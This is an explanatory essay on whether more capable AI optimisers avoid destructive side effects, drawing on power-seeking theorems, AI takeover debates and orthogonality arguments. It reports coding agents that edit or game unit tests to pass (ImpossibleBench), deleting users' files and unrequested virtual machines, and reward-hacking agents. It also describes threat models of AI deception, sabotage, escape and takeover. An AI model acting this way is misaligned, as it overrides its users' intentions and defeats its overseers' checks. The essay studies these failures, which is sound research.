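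One reader predicted that such a system would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots, since these are useful for almost anything. Wentworth and Lorell replied that it would do so only where this didn't interfere with a wide range of other goals, and that it would make the batteries and robots available to others. Writing down those conditions is still an open problem, and their proposal includes a research plan for solving it.

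The proposal would work by building an agent with a different kind of goal. An ordinary paperclip maximiser would maintain a steelworks while it needed steel, then turn the steelworks into paperclips. Another reader compared the conditions on subgoals to internal prices, with each part of a plan paying for the ore or robot time it uses. An indifferent agent would price a forest only if another part of its plan needed the forest.

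Morari also relies on subgoals, arguing that any agent managing a complex world must divide its goal into parts, that these parts will conflict as a company's departments do, and that whatever settles the conflicts is functionally equivalent to ethics. But a company whose departments cooperate perfectly can still poison a river, so settling an agent's internal conflicts does not ensure that it preserves its surroundings.

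### Keeping one's own options open

If many plans need the same things, an agent with almost any goal has a reason to acquire them. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of this for Markov decision processes in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. In these models, an agent's actions move it between states, and a reward function gives each state a value. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the most reward possible.

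For example, a robot in a corridor can either switch itself off permanently or enter a hall and then settle permanently in the library or the kitchen. If only its final state matters, and it never values two final states equally, its goal amounts to a ranking of three outcomes: off, library and kitchen. Being off comes first in two of the six possible rankings and one of the rooms comes first in the other four, so entering the hall is the best policy for two-thirds of the rankings. With nine rooms, it would be the best policy for nine-tenths.

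Turner and colleagues' proof uses a symmetry between the options. If being off is best under some goal, swapping the values of "off" and "library" gives a new goal under which entering the hall is best. The same swap leaves the kitchen first in any goal that already ranked it first. Every goal that favours being off therefore has a partner that favours entering the hall, and the goals that rank the kitchen first, which also favour entering the hall, are left over.

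They define an agent's power in a state s as how well it could do from there on average, across a range of reward functions R:

$$\text{POWER}(s, \gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; E_R\big[V^*_R(s, \gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

V*_R(s, γ) is the most reward the agent can collect in total from s, with γ setting how much later rewards count. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The robot's power is 1/2 when it is off, because it receives the reward of one state, which is 1/2 on average. In the hall its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such rewards.

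This definition covers only the robot's own options. Suppose its owner also wants a room to herself. If the robot leaves the hall door open, she arrives first and picks a room at random, and the robot gets the other one, which is worth 1/2 on average. If it locks her out, it gets its favourite room, which is worth 2/3 on average. Locking the door is better for every goal that values the two rooms differently, although it leaves the owner with no room. The robot would let her in if she were the only one who could charge its battery, but only because it depended on her.

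*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* states that agents that seek resources for a badly specified goal will compete with humans for a limited supply. It also extends the theorems to many non-optimal ways of making decisions, and shows that the tendency to seek power becomes more common as the power at stake increases.

### Criticisms of the theorems

We can't predict which goal training will produce by counting possible goals. Power also depends on which reward functions go into the average. For example, if the robot were certain to value only being off, being off would give it the most power. Turner and colleagues made no claim about when large AI systems might start to seek power, and expected later work to connect their theory with trained systems.

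The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the theorems fall well short of showing that AI systems would disempower humanity. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims:

- some things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals;
- a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things;
- they would pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently if they succeeded.

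The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also treats the first two claims separately. Thorstad explains the difference by noting that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The third claim is stronger still, since very few people who want money also want to rule the world.

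Thorstad applies this to AI systems whose goals differ from what people want. A system that gave slightly too much weight to people drinking green tea would have such a goal, but it would hardly be a threat. A system would be a threat only if it gave far too little weight to human disempowerment, or valued something else enough to outweigh any harm to people. Thorstad sees no good argument that developers will build systems with goals that bad. When he told GPT-4o to imagine it was superintelligent and had to cure cancer as fast as possible, it refused to give everyone tumours to speed up its research.

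A good answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a system would do, because the system could understand what people want and still pursue something else. But Thorstad's main point doesn't depend on that example. Real agents may have several values, and the theorems don't show that power would override all the others. Thorstad, for instance, stays out of the bank because he cares about things other than money. This is a reason to doubt that future AI systems will be indifferent to people, but it gives an indifferent robot no reason to leave the door open.

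### The price of sparing people

Soares's essay gives several reasons why an AI system that doesn't care about people at all would kill them. It could use the energy stored in living things to think or build faster. Surrounding the Sun with solar collectors would freeze the Earth, even if the system never touched the planet. And people who had built one superintelligence might build another, which could become a rival. Soares thinks it would be easier for the system to take people apart than to monitor them well enough to prevent this.

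Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that Soares should have estimated how much the system would gain. He guessed that killing everyone would increase its resources by a billionth to a trillionth. Keeping the Earth habitable would delay its expansion by closer to a month than a year, and it would lose a minuscule share of the resources it could eventually reach. He thought a very powerful system could protect itself from people using less than a trillionth of its resources.

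Christiano estimates that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Most societies would pay much more than that to preserve the environment, or to avoid killing people they mostly don't care about. He argues that even a very weak preference for or against human survival would therefore matter more than the resources.

Yudkowsky's essay explains why an optimiser might not spare the Earth even if it would lose very little by doing so. The Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. The same share of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion would be about $77. Arnault could easily afford to give a stranger that much, but he would need a reason to give it to that particular stranger.

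The robot and its owner can be used to test this. With two rooms, leaving the door open costs the robot an average of 1/6. With n rooms, the average cost is:

$$\frac{n}{n+1} - \frac{n-1}{n} = \frac{1}{n(n+1)}$$

With a thousand rooms, that is about one part in a million. The robot still locks the owner out if locking the door takes no effort and it gains nothing from her presence, but it leaves the door open if it values her having a room at even two parts in a million.

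A more capable agent may find a way to preserve the Earth while giving up less, which lowers c. This may be enough to save the Earth if b is small but positive, but if b is zero, the agent still destroys the Earth unless c is also zero. Soares and Christiano therefore disagree mainly about how likely an AI system is to care a little about people. Christiano argues that preferences form in messy ways, and that nobody has a convincing model of an AI mind under which it would almost certainly not care at all. Soares thinks such a system is moderately likely to care slightly about something like humans, but that it might then build an improved imitation and let the originals die.

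*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives rough estimates for a world in which AI systems have already seized power against their developers' intentions. It estimates about an 85 per cent chance that the systems would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they cared or because somebody else would reward them for it. It also estimates about a 20 per cent chance that a small motive would not be enough to protect people from the systems' industrial expansion. Together, these figures give a roughly 70 per cent chance that such a motive exists and is sufficient.

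Even then, the rest of the Earth might not survive. The author points out that an AI system would give up less by keeping people alive in a shelter while it boiled the oceans than by sparing the whole planet, and less still by keeping only digital copies of their minds. A system that cared about people just enough to make the smallest of these sacrifices would destroy almost everything else.

One reader objected that caring slightly about the Earth is different from being willing to spend a small share of one's resources on it. A billionth of the reachable universe might be a galaxy with a hundred billion stars, and an agent that valued the Earth as highly as a million stars would give it up for the galaxy. The reader compared this with a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05, and who spends the whole budget on peaches rather than 1 per cent of it on apples. The author replied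 that he had used "small motive" to mean a willingness to spend that small share, and that people often show this kind of restraint, since few would kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy.

An AI system may also lose much more by preserving its surroundings while it is still competing with others. A delay of a few days matters little to a system with no rivals, but one of several competing systems could lose a large part of what it hoped to win. Christiano thinks conflict of this kind is the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. He also expects weaker AI systems to have more reason to kill people, because they may need threats or violence to gain control, while a much stronger system could contain people with few resources. This gives some support to the idea that destruction is a sign of weakness, but the weakness here is a lack of power over opponents, which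 better search would not necessarily fix.

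## What trained systems show as they become more capable

Researchers can't yet observe a system able to take the Earth apart, but they can make a small system more capable and see whether it does more or less damage. In most of the published results that seem to answer this question, something else changed along with capability.

### What a fair test needs

Suppose someone wants to find out whether stronger robots break fewer vases. A fair comparison has four requirements:

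- All the robots have the same objective. If only the stronger robot's instructions mention vases, the test measures the effect of the instructions.
- Search strength varies and little else does. Versions of one robot are better than robots from different makers, which differ in many ways.
- The tester counts broken vases separately from successful crossings. A robot that never leaves its corner breaks nothing, and a combined score could hide that.
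- No robot has had training against breaking vases that the others missed.

Commercial AI systems rarely meet the last requirement, because developers try to make each new model both more capable and better behaved. Suppose an old model does damage in 30 per cent of tasks, and its more capable successor, after special training against damage, does damage in 10 per cent. If the same training would have brought the old model down to 5 per cent, the extra capability made damage more frequent, even though the fall from 30 to 10 per cent looks like support for the selection claim.

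### Nine flawed rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) came close to a fair test in four simulated environments. Their agents controlled cars on a road network, set social-distancing rules during a COVID outbreak, flew a plane in the Atari game Riverraid, and gave insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes. In each environment, the researchers trained the agents on a proxy reward, then scored them on a "true" reward that represented what the designers wanted.

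They varied capability mainly by changing the size of the agents' neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000. As checks, they also varied training time, how finely an agent could control its actions and how accurately it could observe its environment. The table shows how the true reward changed as the networks grew.

| Environment | What the designers want | Flaw in the proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
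| Traffic | short commutes, gentle driving | penalises acceleration too little | no drop |
| Traffic | same | penalises lane changes too little | sudden drop |
| Traffic | same | counts average speed, not commute time | sudden drop |
| Traffic | same | measures speed only near a junction | sudden drop |
| COVID | low health, economic and political costs | gives health too little weight | no drop |
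| COVID | same | ignores political cost | sudden drop |
| Riverraid | points and smooth flying | gives smoothness too little weight | no drop |
| Riverraid | points | rewards survival without shooting | no drop |
| Insulin | low cost to the patient | counts health risk, not cost | drop |

The traffic agent that maximised average speed had to get a car from a slip road onto a busy highway. With smaller networks, the agent let the car merge, which slowed the other drivers slightly. With larger networks, it stopped the car on the slip road and never let it merge. This can raise the average speed. Suppose there are 20 cars on the highway and one on the slip road. If the car merges and all 21 travel at 20 metres per second, the average is 20. If it stands still and the other 20 travel at 25, the average is 23.8.

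Pan and colleagues call such a sudden change in behaviour a phase transition. A designer who had tested only smaller networks would have had little warning of it. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad agents automatically by comparing their actions with those of a smaller agent that people had already checked. Each detector did little better than chance on at least one task.

In most cases the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated across runs, but optimising the proxy could still lower the true reward. The correlation was also weaker in fully trained agents than in agents at the start of training, whereas in the correlation model the relationship between score and damage is fixed.

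These experiments varied capability while keeping each proxy fixed, and no agent was trained to be more careful than the others. However, a fall in true reward does not always mean damage. Only the traffic agents left anyone stranded. The larger COVID agents imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low. They lost true reward because the public might resent restrictions before seeing many people fall ill. The larger insulin agents reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin, which made treatment more expensive.

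In the version of Riverraid that rewarded survival without shooting, larger networks flew more skilfully, shot less and scored more points, which appears to support the selection claim. But the proxy penalised shooting, just as a robot might lose points for each broken vase, so the result doesn't show that more capable agents avoid destruction without such a penalty. Some agents also found a bug that halted the plane at the start of the level, which let them survive without flying anywhere.

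The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. Pan and colleagues chose all nine for their flaws, so this isn't an estimate of how often real objectives go wrong. With one of the other four proxies, which gave too little weight to smooth flying, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

### Optimising against a learned reward

Researchers can vary search strength more precisely with language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens when a model's answers are optimised to score highly on an imperfect measure of quality. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, because collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict which of two answers the gold model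 would score higher.

They then optimised answers against each proxy in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce higher-scoring answers. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell.

To describe the curves, they used d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original one. If the original model's average gold score counts as zero, the fitted formulas are:

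$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants α and β differ between the two methods. Roughly, α describes how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β how strongly overoptimisation pulls it down. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence depends only on the number of answers:

$$d^2 = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold score is about 1.18 with 100 answers, peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400, and falls to 1.16 with 60,000. The peak comes at d = α/(2β), so a smaller β lets the search go further before the gold score starts to fall. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

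Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, and more training data generally helped too. Both changes made the proxy a better objective, but searching harder against the same flawed proxy eventually made the answers worse.

Gao and colleagues also compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model gave better answers from the start and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance (d) from its starting point. The gap between its proxy score and its gold score was also nearly the same, so it exploited the proxy's flaws about as much as the smaller model did. This evidence is weak because they tested only two sizes and thought their models were not capable enough to manipulate the proxy actively.

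*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train a language model on people's preferences without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted them about as well. Smaller models were more prone to the crude mistake of relying on simple features such as the length of an answer. The effect of training data is less clear. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data without finding an explicit law for it.

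All these experiments score the quality of text. They show that a stronger search can give its designers worse results, but they do not measure side effects, because a bad answer does no damage unless somebody acts on it.

### Strong optimisers that take small steps

One recent result seems to show that capable optimisers favour low-impact solutions. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 15 language models to improve solutions to eight tasks, including finding short routes between cities, writing better prompts, discovering equations that fit data, and packing items into as few bins as possible. In each of 30 rounds, a program gave the model some of the best solutions so far and prompted it for ten new ones. They ran this process twice for each model and task.

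The best optimisers made frequent, small improvements and gradually concentrated on one region of possible solutions. Weaker ones drifted between very different solutions, occasionally made a large gain and then stalled. Producing more novel solutions didn't predict a better final result. The rate at which a model improved on its best solution so far explained about twice as much of the variation in results as its ability to solve the tasks without this iterative process.

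Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the small steps themselves mattered. On average, models that made larger changes did worse. But once the analysis accounted for how often a change improved on the solution it started from, the size of the change had almost no effect. When they replaced some of a strong refiner's suggestions with those of a weak one, results got worse, especially on the route and packing tasks.

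This study measures distances between candidate solutions, such as how many links two routes share or how similarly two formulas behave. These distances indicate little about how much a solution changes the world. Removing one word from the path in a command that deletes a folder can delete everything a user owns instead of some temporary files. Rewriting a program in another language changes every line but may leave its effects the same.

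Small improvements can also add up to a destructive solution. Suppose a robot is scored only on speed and improves its route by shifting it a few centimetres at a time. If the fastest route runs through a vase, a robot that reliably refines its route will get there, while one that keeps trying unrelated routes may never find it. The study compared models of different ability on the same tasks but didn't measure damage, so it isn't evidence for or against the claim that more capable optimisers avoid destructive solutions.

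### Models that cheat on tests

Programmers check their code with unit tests, which run part of a program and compare the result with the expected one. A coding agent that can't pass a test honestly may change the test or write code that detects it. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured this by giving agents tests that contradicted the specification for the code. If the specification implied that a function should return 4, the test might require 5. The agents had instructions to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, so any agent that passed had cheated.

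GPT-5, the most capable model tested, cheated to pass 76 per cent of the impossible tasks in one set based on real software projects. In another set, whose tests contradicted each other, it passed 54 per cent. On short programming problems with one altered test, it passed only 2.9 per cent. More capable models generally cheated more, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and less capable Claude Sonnet 3.7.

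The stronger models had more ways to cheat. When one test required the same value to equal two different pieces of text, GPT-5 wrote a new kind of object that counted as equal to any text. Claude models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3, another OpenAI model, also wrote special code for particular tests or recorded how often a test had called a function.

Two flaws keep this comparison from being a fair test. The models had different developers and training, which could explain why newer Claude models cheated less. The score also counts only successful cheating, so a weak model that tries to cheat and fails is counted as not cheating. A higher score could therefore mean that a model tries to cheat more often or that it is better at cheating. The agents cheated more often on tasks whose original versions were easier, as we would expect if cheating on a large software project takes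 skill.

Zhong and colleagues also varied the instructions for the same model. GPT-5 cheated on 92 per cent of the short problems with contradictory tests when told to implement the specification and pass all the tests, but on only 1 per cent when told to stop and report flawed tests. On the larger projects, giving it a way to ask for human help lowered its cheating rate from 54 to 9 per cent. GPT-5 could report the problem all along, as the availability claim would predict, but often did so only when the instructions or the available options encouraged it.

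Anthropic included its own impossible tasks in the system card for Claude Opus 4.1, which reports the model's safety tests. According to Zhong and colleagues, the card does not disclose how Anthropic built or scored those tasks, which makes the two sets of results hard to compare.

### Systematic errors and random ones

Capable systems may do damage by accident rather than by pursuing a flawed objective too well. In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the "hot mess" theory that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, meaning that a single goal explains less of what they do.

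Sohl-Dickstein's first evidence was a survey of 14 colleagues and friends with backgrounds in neuroscience or machine learning. Some listed 60 entities (animals and other organisms, people, organisations and AI models), some ranked the list by intelligence, and others ranked it by coherence. Entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. He called this a pilot experiment. The participants disagreed widely about coherence, and he noted that clever behaviour might look incoherent to people who couldn't follow the plan behind it.

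He also pointed out that a less coherent agent could still be more effective. Suppose one agent has 10 units of ability and applies 80 per cent of it to a goal, while another has 100 units and applies 30 per cent. The second agent is less coherent, but it applies 30 units to its goal, compared with the first agent's 8.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested the theory by giving models the same question many times, usually at least 30. They divided the error into two parts:

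$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer lies from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. A drone that always shoots people in hats has high bias, while one that misses in every direction has high variance. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, so it can rise while a model improves. If total error falls from 0.40 to 0.10 and variance falls from 0.10 to 0.06, both kinds of error shrink, but incoherence rises from 25 to 60 per cent.

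Hägele and colleagues tested models on science and general-knowledge questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors became more random as models reasoned for longer or took more actions, even when comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Model size had a less consistent effect. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors became more systematic on easy questions, but stayed equally random or became more random on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy.

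In a simpler experiment, small language models were trained to imitate an optimiser moving step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning they learned where to go faster than they learned to follow a long path there reliably. Averaging several answers to a science question reduced the variance, but an agent often can't do the same with an action like deleting a file, because it can't undo the deletion and try again.

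Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This offers some support for the diagnostic claim, because a destructive accident would reveal poor control over a long series of actions. But the study measures errors against a correct answer or a set of tests, so a coding agent that passed every test and deleted the user's photographs would have an error of zero.

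The tasks also had objectives that closely matched what the researchers wanted. Hägele and colleagues warn that bias from a badly specified objective could come to dominate, because greater capability reduces the other sources of error but not this one. Pan and colleagues trained their traffic agents on such an objective, and the larger agents stopped the car on the slip road.

### Coding agents that delete files

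OpenAI directly measures one kind of damage done by its Codex coding agents, the loss of users' work. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's changes during a task.

OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5.3-Codex alongside a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded it for leaving those edits in place. It also prompted the agent to ask the user about conflicts, and tested whether it preserved the user's changes. This training penalises one kind of damage, much as a designer might penalise a robot for breaking vases. If the model then destroys less work, this doesn't show that better search would have had the same effect. The need for the training suggests that better coding ability alone had not solved the problem.

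OpenAI reports that in tests of coding agents, GPT-5.6 went beyond users' intentions more often than the older, less capable GPT-5.5, although it did so rarely. In Tabbit's summary of the results, GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, scored 0.83 for avoiding the destruction of data, compared with 0.88 for GPT-5.5. Both scored 0.44 when the test also required correct work, so the newer model was no better at finishing the job without destroying data.

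One example from OpenAI's internal use is hard to classify. A user gave GPT-5.6 Sol permission to delete three virtual machines, which are simulated computers. It couldn't find them, so it deleted three others without asking, and later acknowledged that unsaved work might have been lost. A better search might have found the right machines, but an agent that cared more about the user's work would have stopped to ask even without a better search.

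The technology news site The Decoder reported that after GPT-5.6 was released, it deleted users' files in "a handful" of cases when it had full access to their computers. The model tried to redefine the address of the user's home folder to create a temporary workspace, and accidentally deleted the home folder. The Decoder quoted OpenAI as calling this "an honest mistake". According to the OECD incident entry *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), developers also reported losing entire databases, but the entry's summary is AI-generated.

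Erasing the home folder did nothing for the task, so these deletions fit the idea that destruction can come from incompetence. That is little comfort, because one of the most capable models then available made the mistake, and the mistake was serious because the user had given the model full access.

The comparison between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 suggests that greater capability doesn't reliably bring restraint. The models also differ in their training, so the comparison can't show how much capability contributed to the difference in behaviour. The developer might have trained the newer model less thoroughly against a particular kind of damage, or trained it so hard to finish tasks that it became less likely to stop and ask.

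### How often and how badly

Even if a more capable system does damage less often, total damage can still rise. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* gives three reasons to expect greater risk from more capable systems.

More capable models may be more likely to deceive their developers and work against them without anyone noticing. Redwood expects this partly because these models can do more reasoning that people can't read, and partly because developers will rely more on training over long tasks. People will also use the models more, give them more access and check less of their work. And the models will be better able to cause harm if they try, for example by secretly sabotaging safety research, escaping their developers' control or competing with people for power.

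Only the first reason predicts that a system will more often want to do something harmful. The second gives it more opportunities, and the third makes each attempt more likely to succeed or more serious if it does. A rough calculation separates these effects:

$$\text{total damage} = \text{number of tasks} \times \text{rate of damage} \times \text{average severity}$$

Suppose a weak agent does 1,000 tasks and causes damage in 2 per cent of them, costing its users £50 each time, for a total of £1,000. A stronger agent causes damage in only 0.5 per cent of tasks. But because it is more useful, people give it 100,000 tasks and access to more valuable data, so each accident costs £2,000. The total cost is £1 million, although the rate of damage is three-quarters lower.

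Wider use and greater access change a system's situation, so they are not evidence against the selection claim, but they matter to anyone deciding whether to deploy the system. For example, a developer who reports only that a new model deletes files less often omits how many files it can access.

Redwood Research also guesses that, if developers took no special precautions against hidden misalignment, systems able to triple the speed of AI research would pose a risk about as bad as a 0.25 per cent chance of an AI takeover. The figure rises to about 5 per cent for systems that made research ten times faster, and to about 25 per cent for systems that could only just automate it fully. Redwood Research calls these personal estimates very uncertain. They also combine all three reasons, so they do not show how the choices of an optimiser with a fixed goal would change.

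### What remains after allowing for training

Greater capability has no single effect on systems that aren't trained to avoid damage. Pan and colleagues found that larger networks lowered the true reward under some proxies but not others. Gao and colleagues found that more search first improved the answers and then made them worse. SafeLife, which measured side effects directly, found that damage fell early in training and then stopped falling. For these systems, the results contradict both the selection claim as a general rule and the claim that every increase in capability makes things worse.

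The results for commercial models are harder to interpret. Newer Claude models cheated less than an older one, while GPT-5.6 went beyond its users' intentions more often than GPT-5.5. Developers had trained each model differently, so either change could have come from training rather than from greater capability. Training and instructions can change behaviour greatly. For example, one prompt almost stopped GPT-5 from cheating on short problems without changing its capability.

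A cleaner test could use a single coding agent. Researchers could ask it for many solutions to the same task, have a program pick the fastest one that passes all the tests, and count the files each solution changes without permission. Picking from 100 solutions instead of 10 would strengthen the search without changing the agent, its training or its instructions. If the chosen solutions changed fewer files without permission as the number of candidates grew, across many kinds of task, that would be direct evidence for the selection claim. If they changed more, it would be hard to attribute the increase to differences in training.

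## Which versions of the claim conflict with the orthogonality thesis

The orthogonality thesis is about which goals a capable agent can have, whereas the proposed test of a coding agent would keep the goal the same and vary only the strength of the search. The thesis contradicts only some versions of the expectation that capable AI systems will leave their surroundings intact, though people often cite it against all of them.

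### Three forms of the thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, pictures intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph on which nearly every point is a possible agent. A brilliant agent might, for example, care only about counting the grains of sand on an island. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end, and by a final goal he means something the agent wants for its own sake.

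He includes the words "in principle" and "more or less" because there are exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. In a footnote, he adds that the thesis is about what is logically possible, and that giving a superintelligent agent a particular goal could still be difficult in practice.

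On Arbital, Yudkowsky separates a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form is that for any goal an agent could feasibly pursue, there is some possible agent that pursues it. The strong form adds that this agent need not be any more complicated or less efficient than the goal requires.

He illustrates the difference with aliens who offer people a fortune for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of paperclips, and they would keep growing food in the meantime. According to the strong form, an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could be at least as good at making them as people who wanted the money. Neither form covers goals that nobody could work out how to pursue, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

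A further claim is that the way people build AI systems is likely to produce arbitrary goals. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, calls this empirical orthogonality. The claim could be false even if arbitrary goals are possible, because the way people build AI systems might rarely produce them.

### The arguments for each form

One argument for the weak form relies on the number of possible minds. If it takes a million bits to describe a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible descriptions, and any of them could be a counterexample to the claim that no mind has a certain property. Arbital calls this argument crude because it equally supports the existence of minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5, which might be too confused to achieve much.

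A better argument comes from the philosopher David Hume, who saw a gap between statements about what is and statements about what ought to be. An agent can correctly answer a factual question, such as how many paperclips a plan would produce, without considering whether paperclips are worth making, so learning more facts doesn't have to change what the agent wants.

Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* gives an argument that doesn't rely on any theory of morality. It starts with AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that maximises whatever reward signal it is given. Nobody can build AIXI, because it requires impossible amounts of computation. But suppose an agent like it, with some goal G, had to design a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue G. If the agent could do this, then a capable machine with goal G is possible.

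Anyone who denies that such a machine is possible has to claim that this designer would fail, that a determined human society would fail after a million years of work, and that no kind of training or evolution could ever produce the machine. Armstrong considers these extraordinarily strong claims, though his argument doesn't prove that the designer would succeed.

The strong form requires evidence that odd goals are not a handicap. Arbital argues that a capable paperclip maximiser need not discover less than a curious agent, because it could work out that studying electromagnetism would eventually lead to more paperclips, and study it for that reason. The maximiser would also have a reason to keep its goal. It would refuse to become kind if it expected this to lead to fewer paperclips, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he would expect people to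 die as a result.

Christiano, commenting on the article, thought Yudkowsky's 99 per cent confidence was much too high. He suggested that systems that only want to expand their influence may have a basic advantage, because a complex agent might need constant effort to stop some of its internal processes from spreading at the expense of its overall goal. He also thought that if orthogonality failed, human values would be more likely to be lost than the goal of making paperclips.

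*Orthogonality is expensive* discusses another reason that a system able to serve any goal equally well can need more resources than a specialist. An agent with a single goal doesn't have to learn about features of the environment that don't affect its reward. A paperclip maximiser could be a specialist of this kind, so the argument doesn't refute the strong form. But it suggests that such an agent might clear a forest without learning what lived there.

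The empirical claim has less support. Bostrom thinks it is probably easier to build a superintelligence that values only the digits of pi than one with human values. If so, human values would be hard to instil, but simple goals would also be more likely than complicated ones, so goals would not be completely arbitrary.

Armstrong's case for the empirical claim was mainly an appeal to ignorance. In *General purpose intelligence*, a draft of the same paper, he argued that people had to treat almost any goal as possible until they knew how advanced AI would work. He expected the possibilities to narrow as the methods became clear. By the time anyone was about to build such a system, it would probably have either the goals its designers wanted or goals produced by a few particular mistakes.

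### Claims that keep the goal fixed

Suppose a paperclip maximiser is planning a factory next to a forest. A weaker version considers only one plan, while a stronger version considers two.

| Plan | Paperclips a year | Forest | Which version considers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the forest and build there | 90 million | destroyed | both |
| Build in an old quarry | 100 million | intact | stronger only |

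The stronger version chooses the quarry to avoid spending money on felling trees. The availability claim is true here because stronger search found a less damaging plan that does the task at least as well. The selection claim is also true because the stronger version chose that plan. If one of these two versions must have done the task, a cleared forest shows that it was the weaker one, as the diagnostic claim predicts.

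Suppose someone invents a cheap tree-felling machine that raises the output from clearing the forest to 105 million paperclips. The gentler plan is still available and would still produce more than the 90 million that the weaker version used to make. But both versions now clear the forest, so the selection claim is false in this case, and we can no longer tell from a cleared forest which version was responsible.

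The maximiser cares only about paperclips throughout, and the stronger version is highly capable in both cases. The orthogonality thesis allows both outcomes because it is about which goals an agent can have, not what the agent will do to achieve them. Morari's argument that agents protect what they depend on is compatible with the thesis for the same reason.

Bostrom warns about agents like this one. A system that calculates digits of pi might cooperate with people while cooperation helped it calculate more digits. If destroying humanity would produce more digits, the system would change its behaviour at once, without any change in its goal.

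The thesis rules out an extreme reading of the diagnostic claim, that a capable agent never destroys anything. Armstrong describes an anti-agent, whose only goal is to frustrate another agent's plans. It might ruin a dead enemy's country because the enemy would have hated that. The selection claim doesn't apply here, since the ruin is part of the agent's goal and not a side effect. But an observer who finds a ruined country can't assume that whoever ruined it was bad at planning. The more common such goals are, the less the ruin suggests weak search, and the thesis leaves open how common they are.

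### Claims that the goal changes

Only the goal-change claim, that agents come to value their surroundings as they become more capable, can directly contradict the orthogonality thesis. The strength of the claim determines which form of the thesis it contradicts.

| Version of the goal-change claim | What it contradicts |
|---|---|
| Every sufficiently capable agent values its surroundings | Bostrom's thesis and both of Yudkowsky's forms |
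| A capable agent can be indifferent to them, but only with extra complexity or lower efficiency | Yudkowsky's strong form |
| Most capable agents that people build will value their surroundings | only the claim that arbitrary goals are likely |

A single agent that changed its goal would not contradict any of them. Bostrom lists reasons why an agent might do so. It might make keeping promises a final goal so that others could trust it. It might drop part of a goal that took up too much storage and hardly ever mattered. Or it might already have wanted to become compassionate. He compares this with people who decide to have a child because they expect to love the child for its own sake, although they don't particularly like children yet.

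Armstrong distinguishes two ways the thesis could fail for systems that people build. Incompleteness means that no superintelligence we build could have goals from certain large categories. Convergence means that every superintelligence we build would end up with one of a small set of goals. Someone who believes that all capable agents come to value nature is predicting convergence.

Armstrong finds convergence very unlikely, and quotes an online commentator who wondered how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. Designers who wanted a system with goal G, and who knew that its goal would tend to change, would do everything they could to prevent this. So would a self-improving system that wanted to keep goal G. Convergence would require all of them to fail. Armstrong also asks why goals that escape their designers' control should converge instead of varying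 widely.

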